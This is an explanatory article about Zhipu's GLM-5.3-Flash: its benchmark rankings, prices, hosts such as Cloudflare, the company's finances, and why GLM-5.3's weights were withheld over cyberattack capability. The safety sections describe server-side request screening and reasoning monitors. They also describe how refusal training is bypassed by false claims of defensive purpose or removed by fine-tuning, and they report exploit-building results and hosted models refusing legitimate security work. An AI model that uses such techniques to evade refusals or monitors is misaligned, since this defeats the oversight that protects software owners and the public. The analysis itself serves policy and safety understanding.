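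LiveBench, which combines tests of several skills, shows a similar pattern. Another directory page, *GLM-5.3-Flash*, lists Flash's average as 72%, which ranks 51st. In LiveBench's agentic coding category, Flash scores 57% and ranks 22nd. It therefore ranks much higher for coding agents than for general use, which fits the emphasis of Zhipu's training.

### What people prefer

On LMArena, people enter a prompt, receive answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In the text ranking of 22 October, Flash placed 35th with a rating of 1476, based on 38,359 votes. The margin of error is about 5 points, so more votes are unlikely to change its position much.

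That ranking adjusts for style, because people tend to prefer longer answers and neat formatting even when the content is no better. Without the adjustment, Flash ranked 44th of 416 models in creative writing. It ranked 35th on WebDev Arena, where people compare web pages that models have built, and 46th on Agent Arena.

These positions are low for a model that matches Opus 4.8 on coding tests. People usually vote after a short conversation, and most cannot check whether a long program works. The arenas therefore measure how helpful and pleasant an answer seems, and they barely test Flash's main strength, finishing long tasks with tools. In WebDev Arena, however, voters can see the finished page. Flash's 35th place there suggests that other models produce web pages that people like better, despite Zhipu's work on visual coding.

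### Flash's position in December 2026

Anthropic released Opus 4.8 on 28 May and had replaced it with Opus 5 by the time Flash came out. Opus 5 scored 63 on the August index, six points more than Flash. So Flash, which has open weights and a far lower price, roughly matched the model that Anthropic was selling three months earlier.

The gap has since grown. On the version 4.3 scale, where Flash scores 42, Willison reports 58 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 55 for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. In November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which is stronger than both.

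According to Artificial Analysis, Flash ranked third among open-weight models on version 4.3 when it appeared, two points behind GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. Kimi K3.1 Pro then raised the best open-weight score by 11 points, but because it is much larger than Flash, far fewer organisations can run it on their own servers.

Flash competes more directly with small, cheap models, and some of these have overtaken it too. In early November, Meta's Muse Ember and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 both scored 36 on the index, eight points more than Flash has on version 5. On version 4.3, Flash had matched OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra at less than a fifth of the cost per task, so the case for choosing it over these newer models depends more on price and open weights than on quality.

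Zhipu itself has gone back to large models with GLM-5.4, released on 23 November without Flash's linear attention.

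## What the model costs, and hosting on Cloudflare and elsewhere

Flash costs US$0.15 per million input tokens and US$0.50 per million output tokens, about a ninth of the dollar price of GLM-5.3. A typical session with a coding agent costs about 15 cents. More than twenty companies sell access to the same weights, including the US company Cloudflare, and some charge much less than Zhipu. People disagree about whether Zhipu can make money at these prices, which depends heavily on how busy it keeps its chips.

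### Zhipu's price list

Zhipu charges one price for new input, a lower price for cached input and a higher price for output. Cached input is the part of a prompt that the server processed in an earlier request. Output includes the model's reasoning as well as its answer.

| Per million tokens | Launch offer | List price | Price in China | Price in China, converted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New input | $0.075 | $0.15 | 0.8 yuan | $0.12 |
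| Cached input | $0.015 | $0.03 | 0.23 yuan | $0.034 |
| Output | $0.25 | $0.50 | 2.8 yuan | $0.42 |

The launch offer ended at midnight Singapore time on 9 September, according to *GLM-5.3-Flash pricing* (Adi, 2026). Zhipu also charges one cent for each web search the model makes. The yuan prices come from LatePost. At about 6.7 yuan to the dollar, customers in China pay roughly a fifth less for new input and a sixth less for output, but slightly more for cached input.

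Zhipu does not seem to have changed the list price since. Artificial Analysis still gave $0.15 and $0.50 on its page *GLM-5.3-Flash* at the start of December. overfeed.news' *Z.ai Raises GLM 5.3 Prices on OpenRouter* (2026) gives much lower prices for 14 November, $0.0399 for input and $0.0784 for output, under the name "Z.ai: GLM 5.3 Flash". The "Z.ai" in that name identifies the model's developer, and the prices are probably the cheapest from any host on OpenRouter. They match the lowest offer on a similar platform run by the US company Vercel.

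### A tenth of GLM-5.3's price and a fortieth of Opus 4.8's

Cloudflare lists GLM-5.3 at $1.40 for new input, $0.26 for cached input and $4.40 for output, which match Zhipu's rates apart from rounding. LatePost gives an output price of $25 for Opus 4.8. Anthropic charged the same output price for the earlier Opus 4.5 and 4.6, with $5 for new input and $0.50 for cached input. The figures below assume that Opus 4.8 has the same input rates.

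| Per million tokens | Flash | GLM-5.3 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | $0.15 | $1.40 (9.3 times Flash) | $5.00 (33 times) |
| Cached input | $0.03 | $0.26 (8.7 times) | $0.50 (17 times) |
| Output | $0.50 | $4.40 (8.8 times) | $25.00 (50 times) |

The claim that Flash costs one tenth as much as GLM-5.3 is approximately correct. It is exact for output in China, where GLM-5.3 costs 28 yuan and Flash costs 2.8 yuan.

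The claim that Flash costs one fortieth as much as Opus 4.8 is less reliable. The Chinese news site Readhub's summary, *GLM-5.3-Flash*, applies it to the discounted launch price, while All About Industries repeats it beside the full list price. During the offer, Flash's output cost a hundredth as much as Opus 4.8's and its new input about a sixty-seventh, so one fortieth understated the difference. At list price, Opus 4.8 costs 17 to 50 times as much, depending on the kind of token. A job with three new input tokens for every output token and no caching would cost 42 times as much on Opus 4.8, which may be the source of the figure. Coding agents use tokens in very different proportions.

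### One coding session

Modal, a US company that rents out computing power and also hosts Flash, estimates that a live session with a coding agent uses 3 million input tokens and 75,000 output tokens. It assumes that 95% of the input comes from the cache. At list prices, the session costs:

| Type of token | Number | Flash | GLM-5.3 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 150,000 | $0.02 | $0.21 | $0.75 |
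| Cached input | 2,850,000 | $0.09 | $0.74 | $1.43 |
| Output | 75,000 | $0.04 | $0.33 | $1.88 |
| **Total** | 3,075,000 | **$0.15** | **$1.28** | **$4.05** |

On these figures, GLM-5.3 costs about 9 times as much as Flash and Opus 4.8 about 28 times as much. Anthropic's surcharge for writing to the cache would add a little to the Opus total. During the launch offer, the session cost 7 cents on Flash, so Opus 4.8 cost about 56 times as much.

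Cached input makes up more than half of Flash's bill. Without caching, the same session would cost 49 cents, over three times as much. In a test by the reseller APIYI (2026), calls with about 160,000 tokens of input cost about half a cent each. An uncached prompt of that length would cost 2.4 cents at list price, or 1.2 cents during the offer, so most of the test prompt was probably already cached.

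Adi advises developers to budget around the output price, since a model that always reasons generates a lot of output. That is good advice for short questions, but output accounts for only about a quarter of the cost of the coding session.

Programmers can also pay a flat fee of $18, $80 or $168 a month for the GLM Coding Plan. Each tier includes a weekly allowance of credits, and use outside weekday afternoons, Singapore time, consumes half as many. Flash's price advantage over GLM-5.3 is smaller in the subscription than through the API, the interface that programs use to call the model. Subscribers get three times as much use out of Flash as out of GLM-5.3, according to Zhipu's document *GLM-5.3-Flash*, while the same money spent through the API buys about nine times as much Flash as GLM-5.3.

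### Why cost per task is a better guide

The cost of a task depends on how many tokens the model uses, as well as the price per token. Suppose a company uses Flash to sort emails, with 500 tokens of input and a one-word answer. The input costs less than a hundredth of a cent. If the model reasons for 1,000 tokens first, the total is almost eight times as high. Users of GLM-5.2 can avoid this by turning reasoning off, according to Cloudflare's documentation for that model, but Flash reasons even at its lowest setting.

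Cost per task includes all of these tokens. Artificial Analysis calculates it as a weighted average over the tasks in its Intelligence Index. Zhipu quotes $0.045 per task for Flash at the discounted prices, and says this level of intelligence previously cost roughly ten times as much. Eden AI gives Artificial Analysis's full-price figure as $0.09, which reduces the advantage to about five times.

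GLM-5.2's output costs less than a fifth as much per token as Opus 4.8's, but GLM-5.2 used more tokens, which offset part of the saving. DeepLearning.AI's *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, citing Artificial Analysis, reports that developers could get similar coding and agent abilities for as little as a quarter of the cost.

On version 5 of the index, Flash costs $0.58 per task, more than six times the August figure, although its list price is unchanged. The newer tasks are longer. The model used 9.74 billion input tokens for the whole index, almost 80 times its output tokens, and output accounts for only about 7 of the 58 cents.

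### Flash on Cloudflare Workers AI

Cloudflare runs a worldwide network of servers that many websites use to deliver pages faster and block attacks. Its Workers AI service runs open models on those servers for a usage fee, so developers don't have to rent or manage accelerators. Cloudflare added Flash within three days of the release. Adi's article, last edited on 29 August, already mentions a free trial there.

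Cloudflare charges Zhipu's list prices of $0.15 for new input, $0.03 for cached input and $0.50 for output. Its model page, *GLM-5.3-Flash*, lists the full context window of 1,048,576 tokens. Cloudflare at first limited the older GLM-5.2 to 262,144 tokens, according to its *Introducing GLM-5.2 on Workers AI*.

Flash on Workers AI accepts images, can call tools, and can stream its answers. Developers can also send requests in batches. Cloudflare's free plan does not include the model, so developers need a paid plan or prepaid credits, but anyone can try Flash in the browser without an account.

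There are two main ways to call it:

- **From a Worker**, a small program that Cloudflare runs on its own network. The developer calls `env.AI.run("@cf/zai-org/glm-5.3-flash", { messages })`, where `messages` holds the instructions and the user's question.
- **From any other program**, over the web. The developer sends the same messages to Cloudflare's address with an account number and a secret key. Cloudflare also accepts requests in OpenAI's format, so software written for OpenAI's models may need only a new address, key and model name.

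Zhipu recommends maximum reasoning effort, but Cloudflare's list of parameters for Flash includes only low, medium and high. The list looks generic, because it also includes audio output, which Flash cannot produce, so "max" may still work. A developer who wants results close to the published scores should check whether it does.

### Which chips Cloudflare uses

Workers AI runs requests on Cloudflare's hardware, not on the Chinese chips that Zhipu's own service uses, so the speed and price of Workers AI can't be used to judge the Chinese cluster.

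Cloudflare doesn't name the accelerators that run Flash, but it has built Workers AI on Nvidia GPUs since launching the service in 2023, so Flash almost certainly uses Nvidia chips too. Cloudflare uses its own inference engine, Infire. For its first very large model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, it wrote custom kernels, divided the model across several chips and separated prefill from decode, according to *Cloudflare Workers AI Adds Large Model Support, Launches with Kimi K2.5*. It may serve Flash in a similar way.

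Cloudflare charges exactly what Zhipu does, which is weak evidence for Zhipu's claim that its chips cost about as much per token as Nvidia's. Hosts often copy the developer's list price, and neither company has published its costs.

### Other hosts

Vercel's page *GLM-5.3-Flash* listed 25 offers in November. Input prices ranged from $0.04 to $0.45 per million tokens, and speeds from 22 to 296 tokens per second. The table shows what the same coding session would cost at some of the hosts, again assuming 95% of the input is cached.

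| Host | New input | Cached input | Output | Tokens per second | Coding session |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | $0.15 | $0.03 | $0.50 | 52 | $0.15 |
| Cloudflare | $0.15 | $0.03 | $0.50 | – | $0.15 |
| DeepInfra (50% off) | $0.08 | $0.02 | $0.25 | 75 | $0.07 |
| GMICloud (50% off) | $0.08 | $0.02 | $0.25 | 26 | $0.07 |
| Modal, Zhipu's version | $0.45 | $0.09 | $1.50 | – | $0.44 |

Modal charges three times Zhipu's price to run the weights as Zhipu published them. It also offers a version prepared by Nvidia, which brings the cost of the session to 15 cents. Modal estimates that a background agent using 30 million input tokens to turn a bug report into a finished code change would cost $3.54 on Zhipu's version and $1.18 on Nvidia's.

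An offer with the lowest input price can still lead to a higher bill if it charges more for cached input. One offer on Vercel charges $0.04 for new input, $0.08 for output and the usual $0.03 for cached input, so the session costs 10 cents. Another charges the same for new input and more for output, $0.13, but only $0.0075 for cached input, so the session costs 4 cents.

Hosts also differ in how often they find a prompt in the cache, from 20% to 98% of the time on Vercel. At a 20% hit rate, the coding session would cost 42 cents at list price. Some of this variation comes from customers, since a host whose users mostly send new documents will have few hits. A developer can only find out what hit rate they would get by testing a host with their own requests.

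The choice of host also affects how long a session takes. Writing the session's 75,000 output tokens takes 48 minutes at GMICloud's speed and 24 at Zhipu's. According to Adi, Artificial Analysis measured 273 tokens per second at the US company Databricks in August. At that speed, the same output would take less than five minutes.

Some of the cheap hosts may also give worse answers. DeepInfra quantizes the weights from the standard download's 8 bits to 4. Artificial Analysis excludes hosts that score below 90% on its accuracy index from its comparison of cost and speed. Token limits can also affect long jobs. One host on Vercel accepts only 131,000 tokens of context, and several limit answers to about 128,000 tokens.

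### Running the model oneself

A company that wants full speed and a long context needs a server with several large accelerators. Eight Nvidia H200s have more than enough memory for the 329-gigabyte download and its caches. The larger GLM-5.3 needs about 464 gigabytes even at 4 bits per parameter. According to overfeed.news, Nvidia's guide describes splitting it across two DGX Station workstations.

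Renting eight H200s at $2.71 an hour each, the price llm-d used in its GLM-5.2 test, costs about $22 an hour. The same money would buy about 150 coding sessions from Zhipu. Few companies run that many every hour, so renting a server mainly makes sense for those that must keep their data on machines they control.

Smaller machines can also run Flash, though more slowly. In *GLM-5.3-Flash FP8 running on 2×L40S (sm_89) + EPYC 9845*, a Hugging Face user describes running the standard 8-bit weights on two Nvidia L40S cards with only 48 gigabytes each. Most of the model sits in the server's 768 gigabytes of ordinary memory, and the main processor does the experts' calculations. That processor has 160 cores, far more than a home computer's. Hobbyists can use much more compressed versions, such as the one vcruz305 ran on a single desktop machine, with some loss of quality.

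### The price rises of 2026

Flash came out while other Chinese models were getting more expensive. In early August, Chen (2026) wrote in *Chinese AI firms shift toward monetization* that leading Chinese developers were moving from aggressive price competition towards higher prices and new commercial licenses.

- **Zhipu** raised prices in April along with GLM-5.1, according to CnTechPost's *Zhipu open-sources flagship GLM-5.1 model and raises prices* (2026). By the end of August, its average API price was about twice as high as at the start of the year. The Pro tier of the Coding Plan rose from 149 to 538 yuan a month, as Ma (2026), in *Chinese AI firm opens online store to sell coding subscriptions*, reports.
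- **Moonshot** charges 100 yuan per million output tokens for Kimi K3, more than three times the price of K2.6. Fortune (2026) gives the price abroad as $15, compared with $4.40 for GLM-5.2.
- **DeepSeek** introduced higher prices on 17 August, with increases of 50% to 1,100% depending on the type of token and the time of day, according to 字母榜's *智谱 VS Deepseek，两条分叉的自进化树* (2026). Output from V4 Flash went from 2 yuan to 4.5, or 9 at peak times.

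The reasons differed. DeepSeek cited a shortage of computing power and said that low prices would eventually eat into its cash flow. Kimi K3 is expensive to run. *The Price of Intelligence* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) estimates from a distributor's test that processing a million input and a million output tokens costs about $17.70 in server rental, though Moonshot's own costs will be different.

DeepSeek's price increase gave Zhipu a chance to compete on price. LatePost reports that use of V4 Flash on OpenCode fell by half after the increase, and argues that GLM-5.3-Flash is cheaper for most ordinary requests. For coding agents, the cheaper model depends on the time of day and how much of the input is cached. Outside peak times, DeepSeek charged 1.5 yuan for new input, almost twice as much as Zhipu, but only 0.05 yuan for cached input, less than a quarter of Zhipu's price. At those rates,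 the coding session would cost about 0.99 yuan on GLM-5.3-Flash and 0.71 yuan on V4 Flash. In a session of this size, DeepSeek is cheaper when more than about 84% of the input comes from the cache. At peak times, DeepSeek's prices double and the same session is cheaper on GLM-5.3-Flash.

Not all the increases lasted. DeepSeek lowered its prices for cached input and output in September with V4.1 Flash, which needs a quarter as much high-bandwidth memory for its KV cache, according to CTB with Zhou Zhou. This probably helped it overtake GLM-5.3-Flash on OpenRouter.

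Zhipu has kept the price of its large models steady since the summer. GLM-5.3 cost the same as GLM-5.2, and GLM-5.4 went on sale through the API on 2 December at its predecessor's price, according to IT之家's *GLM-5.4 API 上线智谱开放平台，价格与上代模型一致* (2026). Flash lets the company compete for customers who care most about price without cutting the price of its flagship.

### Whether Zhipu can make money

Zhipu published its results for the first half of 2026 five days after releasing Flash. They cover January to June, so they include no income from the model.

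| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 191 million yuan | 954 million yuan |
| Revenue from the API and open platform | 29 million yuan | 825 million yuan |
| Gross margin on that business | −0.4% | 24.6% |
| Gross margin, whole company | 50.0% | 26.4% |
| Research and development | 1.60 billion yuan | 2.13 billion yuan |
| Adjusted net loss | 1.75 billion yuan | 1.96 billion yuan |

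Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service, such as computing. It does not cover research.

Zhipu's management argues that the business is turning around. Its board secretary, Xiao Lei, told investors that the change in where revenue comes from matters more than its growth, as 吕 reported. Zhipu used to earn most of its revenue by installing models on customers' own systems. Now 86.5% comes from its cloud service, which no longer loses money on each sale. Higher prices, more traffic and cheaper inference all helped, according to 李. The company also says its cloud platform's annualized revenue reached US$1.6 billion in August, up from US$1 billion in early July.

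AIX财经's *营收涨4倍、亏损20亿，智谱还没证明自己* (2026) is more sceptical. Gross profit grew by about 160 million yuan, but research spending grew by about 540 million, so Zhipu's adjusted loss widened. The annual rate of US$1.6 billion is August's revenue multiplied by twelve, and revenue may not stay at that level. 周 (2026), in *智谱上半年亏20亿，跑天猫卖Token能解盈利困境么？*, also notes the fall in the overall margin. Zhipu opened a shop on the Chinese retail site Tmall in September to sell its Coding Plan, and 周 asks whether this can help reduce its losses.

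Both sides' figures are correct. Zhipu's losses are growing, but they are shrinking quickly relative to its sales, from 9.2 yuan for each yuan of revenue to 2.1. If Zhipu kept making August's revenue of roughly 900 million yuan a month at a gross margin of 24.6%, it would earn about 1.3 billion yuan of gross profit in six months, enough to cover about 60% of research spending at the first half's level. It would need a higher margin or much more revenue to break even.

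DeepSeek earned a gross margin of 82.9% on its API in the first seven months of 2026, before its price increase, according to a report in The Information cited by CTB with Zhou Zhou. DeepSeek aims to recover the cost of its equipment within ten months.

Whether Flash covers its costs depends on how much of the cluster's capacity Zhipu can sell. In the coding session, Zhipu earns about 4.7 cents per million tokens, counting input and output together. At that price, the trial's rate of 10 trillion tokens a day would bring in about US$170 million a year, and the announced capacity of 100 trillion would bring in US$1.7 billion. Buying 100,000 Ascend 910Cs at this year's prices would have cost Zhipu US$1.3 to 1.6 billion. Revenue would cover that within a year at full capacity, but would take at least seven years at the trial's rate, longer than the five years over which companies usually write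 off such equipment. Electricity, servers and staff would add to the cost, and Zhipu may rent its chips rather than own them.

Other hosts make it harder for Zhipu to find enough customers for the cluster, because they didn't pay to train the model and can sell it for less. Zhipu has time to find them, since the US$4 billion from its July share sale would cover almost seven years of adjusted losses at the first half's rate. But its plans could use up the money much sooner. All About Industries, citing Bloomberg, reports that Zhipu has partly opened a one-gigawatt data centre in China, which would need hundreds of thousands of chips to fill.

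## Why Flash's weights came out at once and GLM-5.3's were held back

Zhipu published Flash's weights on the day it announced the model. It held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because that model had become better at attacking software than the company expected. Zhipu used the time for a safety review but has said little about the results. Most of the protections it described run on its own servers, so people who download the weights don't get them. Zhipu does not appear to have published a safety evaluation of Flash or explained why it treated the two models differently.

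### Two releases in two weeks

| Date (2026) | GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Zhipu announces the model and withholds the weights | – |
| 20 August | Weights still withheld | Free anonymous trial begins |
| 26 August | Weights still withheld | Zhipu announces the model and publishes the weights |
| 28 August | Zhipu publishes the weights | – |

Zhipu had released a model before its weights in the past. GLM-5.2's weights came out three days after subscribers got the model, according to *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* (Willison, 2026). The gap for GLM-5.3 was eleven days longer.

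Sources disagree about when Zhipu released GLM-5.3's weights. noze's *GLM-5.3* gives the date as 25 August, three days ahead of schedule. But IT之家's *GLM-5.3*, published on 29 August, says Zhipu opened the download the night before, and Unsloth has offered compressed copies since 28 August. The earlier date may be when Zhipu created the download page.

Sources also disagree about who could use GLM-5.3 while its weights were held back. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that only selected security partners had access, but the AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote in *GLM-5.3* on launch day that the model was already available in the GLM Coding Plan. Lambert is probably right, because Ben Davis compared Ox Alpha with GLM-5.3 about a week later. The security partners may have had a version with fewer restrictions than ordinary subscribers had.

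### Why Zhipu delayed GLM-5.3

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working way to use it. For example, a program has a vulnerability if it reserves space for a 100-character file name but never checks the name's length. An exploit would be a file whose overlong name makes the program run the attacker's code. Attackers need an exploit to turn a flaw into an attack, and writing one is usually harder than finding the flaw.

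Zhipu says in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected" as it scaled up post-training. The largest gains were in exploitation. On Zhipu's own tests, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 for finding flaws, up from 77.2 for GLM-5.2, and 54.4 on ExploitBench, a test of exploit writing, up from 24.4.

Zhipu had trained for part of this capability, though the model card calls it "emergent". The company added data and simulated tasks that rewarded the model for finding security flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Unexpectedly, the model also became much better at exploiting them.

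In its launch post, which Lambert quotes, Zhipu said these abilities help defenders find and fix weaknesses earlier but also "create clear dual-use risks", meaning attackers can use them too. It therefore planned to have selected security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings first, then widen access, and release the weights last.

### What the review involved

Zhipu described three protections, according to Lambert and to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026):

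- **Request screening.** A classifier checks each request for signs of misuse. It could stop "write a program that takes over this router" before the model starts to answer.
- **Monitoring.** Another system follows the model's reasoning while it works. This can catch a request that looks harmless at first, such as testing a login page that turns out to belong to someone else's bank.
- **Refusal training.** Zhipu trained the model itself to turn down malicious tasks.

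Zhipu also recruited partners through an application form. Hugging Face's copy, *GLM-5.3 Cybersecurity Partnership Program*, invites organisations in AI, cybersecurity, research and technology to apply. When the weights came out, Li Zixuan, who runs Zhipu's international brand, said the company had added two weeks of comprehensive safety evaluation because of the model's cyber abilities.

Zhipu published far more about the model's skills than about its safety. The model card gives scores on three cybersecurity tests and describes the settings, including the number of tasks, the time limits and the websites the model could reach. noze points out that this lets others repeat the tests or dispute the results. The card contains nothing similar for the safety review. It doesn't name the partners, describe what they tried or state the standard the model had to meet before release. It also doesn't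 give the share of harmful requests the model refused, before or after the two weeks. The German trade site KIberblick concludes in *GLM-5.3* that outsiders cannot judge what the delay achieved.

The published results of GLM-5.3's red-teaming trials do not show whether the model refuses to help criminals. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) describes "intensive red-teaming trials" with Tsinghua and Nankai universities and security companies such as Qi An Xin. Red-teaming an AI model usually means attacking it to find weaknesses in its safeguards, but in these trials the partners used the model to look for flaws in other people's software. Zhipu's public register listed 2,436 such flaws in 269 open-source projects on 18 August, according to noze's earlier article, *GLM-5.3*. One company, Clouditera Security, had submitted 56% of them. Zhipu had announced most of these findings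 at the launch, before the two-week review began, so most of them did not come from the review.

### Which protections remain after a download

Request screening and monitoring are separate programs that run on Zhipu's servers, so the download doesn't include them. Every copy of the model does have the refusal training, because that training changes the model's parameters.

| Protection | Where it works | In a downloaded copy |
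|---|---|---|
| Request screening | On the server | Missing, unless whoever runs the copy adds it |
| Monitoring | On the server | Missing, unless whoever runs the copy adds it |
| Blocking an attacker's account | On the server | Impossible for someone who runs the model alone |
| Refusal training | In the weights | Present, but removable |

Users can get around refusal training by misleading the model about their purpose. With GLM-5.2, some hackers only had to say they wanted to protect their company from password-guessing attacks, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Users can also train the model further on examples in which it carries out harmful requests, until it no longer refuses. *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk as Open-Model Fight Escalates* (2026) notes that researchers have found this surprisingly easy.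 Retraining a model as large as GLM-5.3 takes expensive hardware, but only one person has to do it, because everyone else can download the altered copy.

Companies that host the weights can add their own filters and close accounts. Each company's customers are then subject to its rules instead of Zhipu's, and attackers can look for the least careful host or rent a server to run the weights themselves.

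Zhipu admitted at the launch that it could not control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public, Axios reported. If the review missed a problem, Zhipu could correct the copy on its own servers and publish a new version, but it could not recall the copies people had already downloaded. By 2 September, users had downloaded GLM-5.3 from its main page 94,403 times.

So the two weeks could have made a lasting difference only if Zhipu used them to strengthen the refusal training or to warn the developers of vulnerable software. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a report from Zhipu's competitor Anthropic, later said that GLM-5.3 had come out "without meaningful safeguards".

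The warnings to developers had barely begun to produce results. Of the 2,436 flaws on Zhipu's register, 2,383 were still under embargo on 18 August. Under an embargo, the finder tells the developers about a flaw first and keeps the details private while they prepare a fix, often for up to 90 days. From 28 August, anyone could download GLM-5.3 and search the same projects for the same flaws.

### Two licenses

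Flash has the plain MIT license, which lets people and companies of any size use the model. Nvidia's catalogue page, *GLM-5.3-Flash*, places downloads under Nvidia's own agreement and lists the MIT license as additional information. A company that prefers the MIT terms alone can get the weights from Zhipu's page on Hugging Face.

GLM-5.3's short, two-language license copies the MIT license almost word for word. It covers the code and configuration files as well as the weights. The one addition is the security review for companies that sell models as a service and take in more than US$10 billion a year. The license defines "Model as a Service" as giving others access to a model, or to fine-tuning, with meaningful control over the inputs, parameters or training data. Zhipu decides what the review covers and how to carry it out.

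According to noze, the definition of selling a model as a service leaves out two kinds of business. One is a company that builds GLM-5.3 into a specific feature of its own product, such as the error checker in an accounting program. The other is a company that only passes requests on to models hosted by others, as OpenRouter does. Cloudflare hosts models and gives customers control over the inputs, but its revenue is well below US$10 billion. The condition mainly affects the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon and Microsoft.

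Li Zixuan described the condition more narrowly than the license does. He said a company above the threshold needs a review only if it plans to offer GLM-5.3 itself as a service to outsiders. As noze and KIberblick read the license, a large cloud company that sells access to any models would need the review before any commercial use of GLM-5.3, even for internal work. Such a company would be wise to get Zhipu's interpretation in writing.

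The condition is poorly targeted as protection against misuse. It requires a review for the largest cloud companies, which are among the hosts best able to screen requests and block attackers, but not for a small host with no safeguards. A criminal would ignore the license anyway. The condition makes more sense commercially, because it gives Zhipu some control over the companies that could take the most hosting business from it. Zhipu has presented it only as a security measure.

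The condition also means GLM-5.3 is not strictly open source, as noze explains. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition, does not accept licenses that require the owner's permission for some uses. GLM-5.3 has open weights but not an open-source license, while Flash has both.

### Reactions to the delay

In July, Mark Witzke, who studies US-China technology policy at the University of California San Diego, told Shen (2026) that China might decide the strongest models were too dangerous to release, especially with open weights. Delaying GLM-5.3's weights was a much milder step than withholding a model altogether, and Zhipu presented the delay as its own decision.

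An AI governance researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, welcomed the delay. The researcher knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly citing safety as a reason to delay releasing weights, and said this showed that Chinese practices for managing the risks of open weights were "becoming more sophisticated". KIberblick considers the delay the main news, since Zhipu usually releases its models quickly.

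Giving a public reason for the delay sets a precedent, so customers and officials can ask whether Zhipu did another review the next time it has a model with stronger cyber abilities. But better risk management would also require evidence that the review worked, and Zhipu has not published any.

Lambert credits Zhipu with encouraging people to look for flaws and fix them, but he argues that this kind of safety "barely matters" if the weights will be public anyway. Even without GLM-5.3, another open model would soon have had the same abilities, and the models that have them are getting smaller and easier to modify. He wants governments or industry groups to help prepare software everywhere for such attacks, because no single company can do it. His argument is a reason not to rely on delays, but they can still help. Even if similar models are only months away, two more weeks give some developers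 time to fix their software.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was more worried about the release. Three days after the launch, he linked to Zhipu's announcement and warned that open models with leading cyber skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". He urged organisations to scan their own systems with AI before attackers do. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) points out that OpenAI sells models that can do this. The advice therefore also suits its business. Unlike Zhipu, which lifted its restriction after two weeks, OpenAI and Anthropic have set no end date for requiring organisations to register before using the models best at writing exploits.

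Others thought the alarm was exaggerated. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* cites a July evaluation of Kimi K3 by the US and UK AI safety institutes. Kimi K3 failed to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome, in any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so in 20 tasks on average. But this is weak evidence about GLM-5.3, because it scored 54.4 on ExploitBench in Zhipu's tests, while Kimi K3 scored 32.2.

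KIberblick argues that GLM-5.3's hardware requirements keep most attackers away. Even the most compressed copy takes up 217 gigabytes, and anyone who can afford a machine for that could also have paid US$20 for access to a hosted model. This is a good argument about cost, but it matters less for attackers who want to avoid a provider that could detect and block them, as KIberblick acknowledges.

The delay held back defenders too. Until the weights came out, companies could use GLM-5.3 only by sending their code to Zhipu, and many cannot do that with confidential programs. Hosted models can also refuse legitimate security work. For example, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's models after leading US models refused to help. Guillermo Rauch, chief executive of Vercel, whose engineers tested GLM-5.3 as a bug scanner, expects its low cost to make it "a boon for defensive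 security work".

### Why Flash did not get the same treatment

Zhipu does not appear to have explained why GLM-5.3 needed a review and Flash did not. Its launch results for Flash cover coding, office work, vision and academic questions, but not finding or exploiting security flaws. While GLM-5.3 was under review, Zhipu gave developers almost unlimited free use of Flash under another name.

Zhipu most likely released Flash's weights at once because Flash is weaker than GLM-5.3. On Zhipu's coding test, Flash scored 5.5 points below GLM-5.3 and about the same as Claude Opus 4.8. If Flash is also close to Opus 4.8 at finding security flaws, it would be about as good as GLM-5.2, which scored 77.2 on that task in Zhipu's comparison, against 78.1 for Opus 4.8. Zhipu had released GLM-5.2's weights in June without a special review, so it may have seen no reason to delay Flash.

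But coding scores are a poor substitute for a security test, because exploit writing can improve much faster than other skills, as Zhipu learned from GLM-5.3. Le Fil IA's *Anthropic affirme que GLM-5.3, le modèle open-weight de Zhipu, égale presque Claude* (2026) reports that Flash, too, built a working attack on Chrome in Anthropic's tests.

Flash is also much easier to run. Compressed as much as the smallest copy of GLM-5.3, it would take up about 90 gigabytes instead of 217. By 2 September, users had downloaded it 441,348 times from its main page, almost five times as often as GLM-5.3. An attacker without a large server is therefore more likely to use Flash, for which Zhipu has published no safety review.

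## What outside testers found about cyberattack abilities

In Zhipu's own tests, GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models at reproducing known security flaws, scoring 84.5 on CyberGym, but trailed them at exploiting flaws, scoring 54.4 on ExploitBench. Five outside organisations have since tested the model, and their results largely agree with Zhipu's. The only reported result for Flash comes from Anthropic, which found that Flash built a working attack on the Chrome browser for about US$20.

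### What Zhipu's two scores measure

In a CyberGym task, the model receives a program's source code and a description of a known flaw. It must write an input that triggers the flaw, usually by crashing the program. GLM-5.3 scored slightly higher than Anthropic's Mythos 5, which scored 83.8, according to the business news site KrASIA.

A high CyberGym score doesn't show that a model can find new flaws. The paper that introduced the benchmark, cited in noze's earlier article *GLM-5.3*, reports 759 crashes. The researchers checked them by hand and confirmed only nine previously unknown flaws.

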